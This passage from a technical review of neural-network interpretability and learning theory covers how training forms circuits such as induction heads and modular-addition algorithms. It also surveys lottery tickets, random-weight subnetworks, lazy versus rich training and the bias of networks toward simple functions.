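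There were no ablations for the full-scale models, and only about 15 checkpoints for the large ones. Something else could also have formed in the same window. For example, if that is when a model first learns to use two layers together, many other two-step circuits might appear then too.

Later ablations support part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance without its induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head hurt in-context copying at least as much as removing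 the head. A large effect from removing a head therefore doesn't mean that the head does the copying alone.

Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt seems to depend more on *function-vector heads* than on induction heads. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that the examples share, such as "give the opposite". The two groups overlap little, but many heads score fairly high on both measures. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) therefore removed the top heads of one kind while sparing any that also ranked near the top for the other. Over 19 language tasks, function-vector heads mattered more. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same for tasks learned from examples. But for predicting ordinary text, the effect of removing induction heads keeps growing with position in the text, and in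 two of its three models it eventually exceeds the effect of removing function-vector heads. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two abilities.

### Why the circuit appears suddenly

Neither head is much use without the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) investigates this by *clamping* (fixing) one part of the computation throughout training and watching how the rest develops. For instance, fixing the copying step shows how quickly the matching step forms by itself. The sudden change came from three interacting subcircuits, each of which can develop more smoothly.

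The idealised parity network also started slowly, because the growth of each relevant weight depended on the other two. A toy circuit shows how much clamping two of the weights changes this. Suppose its output is a × b × c, the target is 1, and the error is half the squared difference. If a, b and c all start at 0.1, the error's slope with respect to a has size 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.999, or about 0.01. If b and c are clamped at 1, the slope has size 0.9, about 90 times as large.

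### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in networks with other moduli, depths and amounts of data. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that small changes to the network can lead to a different method. They call the method described above the *clock* and the other the *pizza*. The pizza appeared when they held the attention constant, so that the head couldn't multiply values and the ReLU neurons had to combine the two numbers.

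The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. With p = 7 and k = 1, four pairs of numbers add up to 2:

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

The two angles are exactly opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. The network has to treat opposite slices as the same, which requires an absolute value. Two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |x| = max{0, x} + max{0, −x}. The score for each answer is then

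|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The pizza algorithm is unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, such as 3 and 6, because their midpoint is close to the centre. A second frequency can make up for this. With k = 2, the midpoint of 3 and 6 is 0.90 from the centre.

The two algorithms give the same answers but produce different scores. In the network with constant attention, the right answer's score depended on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one of that network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula about 75%. With that one circle, the network got only 33% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, which the pizza formula also predicts.

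Gradually turning the attention back on made networks switch fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks probably use both algorithms, with some circles used for one and some for the other.

Most of their successful networks were not clean examples of either the clock or the pizza. Among networks with perfect test accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer represented the numbers as circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. These shares are low partly because the definition was strict, requiring the main components of the representation to be almost pure waves. But some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. Modular addition is probably the best-understood task in this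 field, yet a typical network trained on it may not contain the textbook circuit.

### The dispute over group operations

A similar question arose for rearrangements of objects. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another gives a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed a method that includes the clock as a special case. It represents each rearrangement as a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. The score for an answer c is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for "a and b combined, then c undone", which is largest when c is right. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and this sum is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Chughtai and colleagues found this family of solutions in all their networks, although different runs used different sets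 of matrices.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). In their account, neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to place 3. If one rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3, and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, the combination must move object 1 to place 5. Enough facts of this kind leave only one possible answer. Power and colleagues had already observed that one network's output weights grouped rearrangements by coset. Stander and colleagues argued that a coset circuit would also produce much of the evidence for matrix multiplication, which therefore couldn't show which of the two a network used.

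*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. It used an unusually strict test, which required an explanation to yield a mathematical proof of a network's accuracy that could be checked faster than trying every input. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

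In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues proposed that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits share one abstract algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any number below 15 can be identified from its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5. For example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A prime modulus has no exact cosets to use, but a neuron can respond to an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and several together identify it, as in the table for p = 7. The theory predicts that in networks with trained embeddings or several hidden layers, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experimental results matched this prediction.

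This is a good account of what the networks have in common, but it doesn't make the clock and the pizza the same circuit. You need the more detailed description, with its pizza formula, to predict which sums a weakened network will get wrong. Whether two runs "find the same circuit" therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

### Cores shared across runs

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) tries to separate what training runs share from what varies between them. He looks for directions along which a network's activity varies a lot and strongly affects the output. A small set of such directions is a *core* if the network still works with only those directions and performs at about chance without them.

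He first trained three transformers on sequences made from four symbols, where the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. The transformers' weights had almost nothing in common. Each hidden state had 64 dimensions, but a three-dimensional core was enough for the task. The three cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, yet after a linear change of coordinates their activities correlated at about 0.99. Sejnowski and Rosenberg saw something similar in NETtalk, where the weights differed between runs but the clusters stayed nearly the same.

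Schiffman then followed three networks learning addition modulo 53. Compact cores appeared at about the same time as grokking, near epoch 800. Within the cores of all three networks, "add 1" acted as a set of rotations, but the frequencies differed between networks. He found the rotations with a method that doesn't specifically look for trigonometry, which answers one objection to the earlier work.

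With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 by epoch 20,000, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. A few dimensions were still enough to do the task, but far more had to be removed before the network failed at it. When he switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

Weight decay can make a circuit more elaborate because it penalises the squares of the weights, which favours spreading the work across many frequencies. Suppose the frequencies are equally useful and their strengths must add up to 1. One frequency of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while 26 of strength 1/26 incur a total penalty of only 0.04. The late network is therefore simpler as measured by the size of its weights, even though it has more parts.

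The growth may not happen in every network. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay for 40,000 epochs and found only five key frequencies, and their network became sparser during the cleanup phase. Their network had one layer instead of two, and their modulus was larger. Schiffman's theory allows for less spreading when frequencies interfere with one another in the weights, but three runs on one modulus are too few to show when this happens.

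He also looked for cores in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each one, a single direction largely controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. Flipping it after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. This shows that very different models can share a variable, though you can't tell from a core which heads and neurons compute it.

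### Turning trained networks into code

If training really finds programs, it should sometimes be possible to write them down automatically. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried this with recurrent networks on 62 small tasks, such as adding binary numbers or summing the last five numbers in a list. Their system, MIPS, works in four steps:

1. **Train.** Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
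2. **Simplify.** Change the coordinates of the hidden state, without changing the network's outputs, so that as many weights as possible become zero or whole numbers.
3. **Make the states discrete.** Group the hidden states into clusters and label them with bits or whole numbers. If a hidden unit only takes values near 0.4, 1.6 and 4.0, for example, the gaps are multiples of 1.2 and the states can be labelled 0, 1 and 3.
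4. **Find formulas.** List which state follows which in a table, then search for the shortest formulas that reproduce it and write them out in Python.

For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The resulting program is the standard ripple-carry adder. It computes each digit as the XOR of the two input bits and the carry, and sets the next carry to 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1. Michaud and colleagues then proved that this program adds binary numbers of any length correctly, which no number of tests on the network could have shown.

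Without the second step, the program for summing the last five numbers was correct but nearly unreadable. Its five variables mixed one another's values, and it contained constants such as 198 and 483. The second step turned it into a program that stored the last five numbers and added them up. Gradient descent had found the simple algorithm, but in arbitrary coordinates, because nothing in training favours readable ones.

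MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. Noise caused some of the failures. In some networks the states were almost discrete, but a few entries in the table were wrong, so no short formula fitted it. Michaud and colleagues say a person could still recognise the intended formula in such a table. These failures reflect a limitation of MIPS and aren't evidence that the networks lack a program.

Other failures came on tasks such as finding the most common number so far, where the networks stored information in continuous quantities that don't fall into clusters. A program with decimal variables might still describe these networks, but it might not be short. Kolen's objection to extracting automata also applies here, since dividing a continuous state into boxes can create a structure that the network doesn't have. MIPS reduces this risk by counting a program as a success only if it gets every answer right.

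The 52% success rate is weak evidence about networks in general. Michaud and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, nearly all of them have short programs, and they dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. They also looked for the smallest network that worked, which left less room for redundant parts. A network trained in the ordinary way on a task with no known program would be a much harder test.

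## Does training build a circuit or select one already present at the start?

Training might build a circuit from nothing or strengthen a rough version already present in the random starting weights, and you can't tell which by watching the circuit form. In the selection view, a large random network has so many subnetworks that a few are already fairly good at the task, and training strengthens one and suppresses the rest. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones. In the construction view, training creates the useful parts.

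If training selects a circuit, you should be able to find it before training, and its weights should need only small changes. If training builds the circuit, a network whose hidden features are frozen at initialization should fail on tasks that ordinary training can solve.

### Lottery tickets

The selection picture owes its popularity to an experiment by Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their procedure has four steps:

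1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights, typically 20% of those that remain.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the copy, then repeat from step 2.

The result is a sparse network with its original starting weights. They called it a *winning ticket* if it could be trained alone to the full network's accuracy in no more steps. In a network of 266,000 weights trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and one with 3.6% still matched the full network. The original starting values mattered, because when they kept a ticket's connections but drew new random weights, it learned more slowly and lost accuracy after much less pruning.

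But a winning ticket still has to be trained, so it is not a working circuit at the start. The choice of connections also comes from a fully trained network, so it already contains information about the task. Frankle and Carbin considered whether the tickets' weights started near their final values, but found that they moved further during training than the other weights. They conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but said they had not tested this.

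The original result also fails on larger networks trained in the standard way. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested very sparse tickets on several image classifiers. For the standard ResNet-20, the subnetwork with weights reset to their starting values was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network and no more accurate than a randomly pruned one. Two large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, lost 2.4 points each.

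The procedure worked again when they rewound the weights to a point early in training. This point was 500 steps in for ResNet-20, or 0.8% of training, and about 5.5% of the way through training for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. To see what had changed by then, they trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same point, with the examples in different random orders, and measured the error at weights along the straight line between the two results. Very sparse subnetworks matched the full network only if the error stayed low along the whole line. So in larger networks, the first few percent of training adds something that the random initial weights lack.

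### Training by deletion

A stronger version of the hypothesis is that some subnetworks of a random network work without any weight training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found such subnetworks with a method called edge-popup. Every weight keeps its random value but gets an adjustable score, and the network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. After each batch, the score of weight w changes by

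−η × w × ∂E/∂w,

where η is the learning rate and E is the error. A connection's score therefore rises if its signal pushes the next neuron in a direction that reduces the error. (This is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance estimate, applied to one connection.) Whether a weight is in the top group has no useful derivative, so the backward pass ignores that step. Connections outside the group also get updates and can return.

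| Network on ImageNet | Weights used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained normally | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained normally | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights, 30% kept | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained normally | 25 million | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, random weights, 30% kept | 7.6 million | 68.6% |

These random weights all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights, the wide network's subnetwork got 68.0%.

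With all its weights in place, the wide network's output was random, so it would be misleading to say that it already recognised photographs. Choosing 30% of its 69 million weights can also take up to 61 million bits of information, several times the amount needed to record every training image's label. Edge-popup uses the gradient to make those choices, so it is a form of circuit search with on-off switches instead of adjustable weights.

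### How large must the random network be?

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that, for any target ReLU network with bounded weights, a random network that is twice as deep as the target and wide enough almost certainly contains a subnetwork with nearly the same outputs.

The proof approximates one target weight at a time. A route through a random hidden neuron multiplies the input by the product of two random weights. With enough neurons, one of these products will be close to the target weight, so you keep that route and delete the others. A ReLU passes only positive values, so each target weight needs one route for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Approximating a whole layer this way takes two random layers, which is why the depth doubles.

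A random weight between −1 and 1 has only a 1% chance of falling within 0.01 of a target weight of 0.5, so finding a single match would take about 100 tries. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) instead add up several random weights in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*. For example, the closest number to 0.5 among 0.62, −0.35, 0.81, −0.94 and 0.17 is 0.62, but 0.62 + 0.81 − 0.94 is 0.49. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, and ten numbers have 1,024. The number of random weights needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

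To match a target network of width d and depth l within an error of ε, the first proof requires a random network with a width of roughly d⁵l²/ε², and the second requires roughly d × log(dl/ε). If d = 100, l = 5 and ε = 0.01, these widths are about 2.5 million billion and 1,100 neurons per layer, ignoring constant factors. Pensia and colleagues also prove that for two-layer networks, the random network must be wider than the target by a factor of about log(1/ε), so their method is close to the best possible.

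These proofs start from a known target, as do the conversions of Boolean circuits into networks. Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find the best subnetwork, because such a method would also solve the hard problem of learning two-layer networks.

The same paper also proves that deleting only whole hidden neurons from a two-layer network is no more powerful than leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights. Each remaining neuron still computes what it did before. Networks of this kind can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron on ordinary Gaussian inputs. Deleting individual weights is powerful because it changes what the neurons compute, which is closer to building new features than to selecting existing ones.

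### The counting argument

John Wentworth argued against the simple selection picture in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021). He found it implausible that a random network contains a neuron that reliably detects dogs. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially or faster with their size, so no network could be large enough for its neurons to match most of them. He allowed that very simple detectors, such as edge detectors, might be present at the start.

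Parity functions make the argument exact. A neuron's squared correlations with all parities add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above 0.1 in absolute value with at most 100 of them. There are about 10³⁰ parities of 100 bits, and each has a small circuit. Even in a random network with a trillion neurons, the neurons together could therefore correlate this well with at most about one parity in 10¹⁶.

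One commenter objected that a random network doesn't have to be very large to contain any given small circuit, by the logarithmic bound above. Wentworth answered that the network contains the circuit only after pruning. Until you disconnect the rest of the network, the neurons in the hidden dog detector don't respond to dogs, so nothing would lead gradient descent to strengthen them. He compared this to a network with many parallel connections between each pair of neurons, whose strengths are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Deleting the right connections could produce any circuit of that size, but it would be odd to say that the original network contained anything useful.

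Another commenter thought this standard was too strict, because gradient descent could combine a useful signal spread over several neurons. That is a fair point, but a thousand neurons have at most a thousand independent combinations, so they can closely approximate only a tiny fraction of 10³⁰ mutually orthogonal parities.

Gradient descent can't learn a random parity of 100 bits either, so this example doesn't show that training *adds* anything. Showing that requires a function that training learns but that was absent at the start, such as the small parities in Barak and colleagues' experiments. There are 27,405 parities of four bits out of 30, and a single random neuron can have a correlation above 0.1 with at most 100 of them. The chance that the target is one of these is less than 0.4%, yet even their single-neuron networks could learn it.

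Training used the Fourier gap, which was present from the start, but the gap only provides information about the circuit and is not a weak version of it.

### Transformers with random interiors

For some algorithmic tasks, training has to build much less of the circuit. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention heads and MLP layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token and its position) and the output layer. For ten-digit addition, they trained about 104,000 parameters and left 25 million random.

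The other tasks were adding modulo 199, finding the value paired with a marker earlier in the input, and checking whether brackets balance. The table gives test accuracy for networks whose residual stream has 1,024 or 16 dimensions.

| Task | Frozen, 1,024 | Fully trained, 1,024 | Frozen, 16 | Fully trained, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a paired value | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
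| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that versions of these circuits exist in a random transformer and that training only needs to find a suitable encoding for the inputs and outputs. They call this *subspace selection*, because the trained embeddings confine the activity to a few directions in which the random layers do the right computation. In the frozen network for modular addition, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation in activity after the first layer, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3%. The circuit was therefore spread over many neurons, unlike a lottery ticket, which is a sparse subnetwork. The frozen network for finding paired values had attention patterns like those of induction heads.

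However, the networks rely heavily on trained embeddings. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy on new modular sums was 0.4%, about the same as guessing. When they also trained the embeddings, this built half of the algorithm by arranging the numbers in circles, as in fully trained networks.

Freezing the interior reduced performance much more on tasks that need many dimensions or a lot of stored information. When memorising random associations, a frozen network got 4.5% right and a fully trained one got 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a frozen network 512 dimensions wide had a loss of 2.64, about as good as a fully trained network only 32 dimensions wide. The best fully trained networks reached 1.35. Frozen networks could imitate small random transformers of up to about 12 dimensions, but their errors rose sharply at 16 and 32.

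Zhong and Andreas leave open whether ordinary training refines the mechanisms they found or uses different ones. Even if a random interior can support a circuit, full training may not rely on that circuit.

### Lazy and rich training

Wentworth's own version of the selection picture replaces subnetworks with the network's first-order expansion:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ) × ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θᵢ.

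Here f is the network's output on input x, θ stands for all its weights, and θ₀ is their starting values. Each derivative is taken at the starting weights, so as a function of x it stays the same during training. You can think of it as a feature, and of the change in the corresponding weight as how much of that feature is added to the output.

The expansion is accurate for small changes. In the first section's training step for the XOR network, it predicts that the output on (1, 1) will fall from 0.5658 to 0.5020, and it actually falls to 0.5013. The important question is whether the expansion stays accurate for the whole of training.

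Training is called *lazy* if the network's features barely change from their starting values. With squared error, lazy training amounts to linear regression on the starting features, and you could solve for the weights without gradient descent. Calling it a search over circuits then has little content, because no neuron learns to compute anything new. If the features change substantially, training is called *rich*, and new intermediate computations can form.

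A network with four weights shows how the scale of the starting weights determines whether training builds a circuit or selects one already present. Its output is (ab − cd) × x, and all four weights start at the same value s, so the output starts at 0. The target is 1 at x = 1. With very small gradient descent steps, a and b grow together, c and d shrink together, and the product ac stays at s². Training stops when a² − c² = 1.

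| Start, s | Final a and b | Final c and d | Change in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.025 | 9.975 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | tenfold |

The feature for a is b times the input. When the starting weights are large, this feature hardly changes during training, so the expansion remains accurate. When they are small, the feature grows tenfold and the cd branch nearly disappears. In a larger network, changes to the hidden weights can also change which inputs a neuron responds to.

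Width matters because many small changes add up. Suppose the output is the sum of n neurons divided by √n, and each weight moves by δ in a helpful direction. The output then changes by roughly √n × δ, so to change it by 1, each weight must move by about 0.1 with 100 neurons but only 0.001 with a million. This is why very wide networks can be lazy. If you divide by n instead, each weight has to move by about 1 at any width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2021) that suitable scaling of the weights and learning rates lets even infinitely wide networks learn features.

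The learning rate also matters. If a step is large enough to overshoot, a linear model diverges, but Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that a real network can instead move to a flatter region far from its start. In *From Lazy to Rich* (2025), Clémentine Dominé and colleagues worked out exactly how certain two-layer linear networks train, and found that the relative scale of the two layers mattered as well as the overall scale.

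A network can also switch from lazy training to feature learning partway through. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) proposed that grokking can happen when a network first fits its training data using its starting features and learns better ones only later. This would explain why grokking sometimes depends on the size of the starting weights, as in *Omnigrok*.

### Which picture fits which network

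Selection describes training best when a network is very wide, its starting weights are large, and its starting features are already good enough for the task. Wentworth thought that most large networks were close to this lazy limit. The discussion under his post gives reasons to doubt that: linearised networks do somewhat worse than ordinary ones, researchers had mostly compared the two on fairly easy problems, and linearised networks can't account for how features are learned.

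The idea that training builds a circuit fits small networks better. The trained adder with 57 parameters has only two hidden neurons, so it starts with hardly any circuits to select from. The idea also fits networks that grok modular addition, because their key frequencies become usable only gradually. But the frozen transformers show that training needs to build less of that circuit in a wide network than it might seem.

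For large language models the evidence is less direct, but it favours the view that training builds circuits. These models have to store many facts and use many dimensions at once, and frozen transformers did both badly. The random starting weights probably still influence which version of a circuit forms, since networks trained from different starting weights often use different frequencies or heads for the same task.

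## Does training prefer small circuits?

Many different circuits usually fit the same training data, so even if training builds circuits, it might not build small ones. The number of weights can't show whether training prefers small circuits, because it is fixed before training starts. It is also a poor measure of complexity. The lecture *NN Generalization* (Isola, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × f(x) + (1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰) × g(x). If f has a billion parameters and g has ten, nearly all of the parameters make no noticeable difference to the output.

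### Four measures of size

"Small" can mean at least four things in a network of fixed size:

- **Active connections**: the number of connections that affect the output.
- **Weight norm**: the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- **Description length**: the number of bits needed to write the network down in some agreed code.
- **Local learning coefficient**: a measure from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes how fast the region of good weights around a solution shrinks as you demand a lower loss.

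The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the low-loss region around a solution shrinks as the allowed increase in loss, ε, gets smaller. This region contains the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's, and its volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring logarithmic factors. If all d weights have to be precise, the region is typically a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. Weights that can vary freely make λ smaller.

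A small example shows how the measures disagree. A network with two ReLU units computes a₁ × max{0, b₁x} + a₂ × max{0, b₂x}, and its output should equal x for inputs between 0 and 1. Here are three solutions:

| Solution | b₁ and a₁ | b₂ and a₂ | Active connections | Squared norm | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 | ½ |
| One unit and a dead one | 1 and 1 | −3 and 0.4187 | 2 | 11.2 | ½ |
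| Two copies of a unit | 0.7071 and 0.7071 | 0.7071 and 0.7071 | 4 | 2 | ½ |

The dead unit never turns on, so it adds no active connections, but it makes the squared norm more than five times as large. Duplicating the unit doubles the number of active connections without changing the norm. The local learning coefficient is the same for all three because the loss depends only on the slope of the output.

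Description length depends on the code. A plain list of weights is longest for the duplicated unit, unless the code has a short way to write repetitions. Hinton and van Camp's noise-based code uses almost no bits for the dead unit, because that unit's weights need hardly any precision. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write each weight as a fraction. This gives 0.1 (1/10) a shorter description than the smaller number 0.02234 (1117/50,000).

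In singular learning theory, λ helps determine which solutions are likely if you draw weights at random in proportion to how well they explain the data. With n examples, a solution with an average loss of L has a probability of roughly e^−(nL + λ ln n). Suppose solution A has λ = 5 and solution B has λ = 10, but B's loss is lower by 0.001 per example. With 1,000 examples, B's lower loss reduces nL by 1, but its higher λ adds 34.5 to λ ln n, so A is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the addition is only 57.6, so B is more probable. The theory therefore predicts a preference for simple solutions that weakens as evidence for a more complex one accumulates. But it describes random draws, and gradient descent may behave differently.

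### Random weights usually give simple functions

A single threshold neuron with two input bits, no bias, and two weights drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero is equally likely to fire on 0, 1, 2 or 3 of its four possible inputs. If both weights are negative, it never fires. If both are positive, it fires on 10, 01 and 11. If they have opposite signs, it fires on two inputs when the positive weight is larger in magnitude, and on one when the negative weight is.

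Chris Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that this pattern holds for any number of bits. With seven bits, the neuron fires on no inputs with probability 1/128. If you instead filled in the 128 rows of the truth table by flipping coins, the probability of all zeros would be 1/2¹²⁸.

Larger networks have a similar bias. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied random networks with seven input bits in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2019). Some functions came up many times. If all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ functions of seven bits were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat one. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which the researchers measured by how well its truth table could be compressed.

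Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that gradient descent finds functions with about the same probabilities as random sampling does, though they relied on approximations for infinitely wide networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), they changed the network so that random weights gave more chaotic functions. This weakened the bias toward simple functions and made generalisation worse, which is good evidence that the bias helps when the data have a simple pattern.

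All of this concerns how simple the *function* is, which is different from how small the circuit is. For example, the evolved and trained skull networks described earlier produced almost the same picture with very different internal structures.

### Guessing weights until they fit

If simple functions are so common among random weights, training might not need gradients in order to generalise. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call *guess and check*:

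1. Draw every weight at random between −1 and 1.
2. Test the network on the training examples.
3. Keep the network if it gets all of them right. Otherwise throw it away and draw again.

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (photographs), using between 2 and 32 training examples. The training sets had to be tiny because a classifier that labels images at random gets all 32 right only once in about four billion tries. LeNet could fit the training examples perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting them didn't guarantee that the guessed networks would generalise. Yet they did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

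Chiang and colleagues concluded that solutions that generalise take up more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. They call this the *volume hypothesis*. If it is true, the preference for solutions that generalise comes mostly from the architecture, and almost any method that fits the data will find one.

However, they compared only networks with similar losses, after correcting for the scale of the weights. They acknowledged that SGD did much better without this restriction, because guessing mostly finds solutions with higher losses.

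Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Its starting weights, between −1 and 1, were unusually large for this network and produced large output scores. Once the network classified the training examples correctly, the loss was already low and the gradient tiny, so training almost stopped with some examples only just on the correct side of the decision boundary. With 16 examples of the digits 0 and 7, SGD got 83.6% of test images right from these starting weights, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initialisation, SGD got 96.3%. Guessing was unaffected, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class has the higher score.

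### More data and wider networks

Guessing is impractical for larger training sets, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated what it would find. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Their program flips a few weights at a time and records how often it has visited each combination of training and test accuracy. It tends to reject moves to combinations it has visited often. To visit all combinations equally often, it must avoid the ones that more networks have more strongly, so the strength of this correction shows how many networks have each combination. Some runs took over three weeks.

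For the basic network, the table compares the test accuracy that gradient descent reached with the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training data. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%.

| Training examples | Random, MNIST | Gradient descent, MNIST | Random, Fashion-MNIST | Gradient descent, Fashion-MNIST |
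|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. In most of their comparisons, the percentage-point gap between random networks and those trained by gradient descent does shrink with more data. But on MNIST the random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage of gradient descent grew when measured as a ratio. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The architecture supplies a lot of the generalisation in these networks, and gradient descent adds to it.

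*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent is necessary in one simplified setting, where networks have to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. For example, if the first row of a matrix is (1, 2), the second row starts with 3, and the rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry is 6. The network represents the matrix as a product of random matrices.

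As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data, whereas gradient descent still generalises. Each entry of the product is a sum over all the hidden units, and with enough units the entries become almost independent, so the known entries don't help predict the missing ones. In linear networks with suitably scaled weights, guess and check instead becomes perfect as the network gets deeper, because a product of many random matrices is dominated by a single direction, which makes its rows nearly multiples of each other.

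*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for ReLU networks. Suppose a network of width w and depth d computes the right function, and you draw random weights for a larger network of width W and depth D until it fits n examples. The larger network's error rate is then at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

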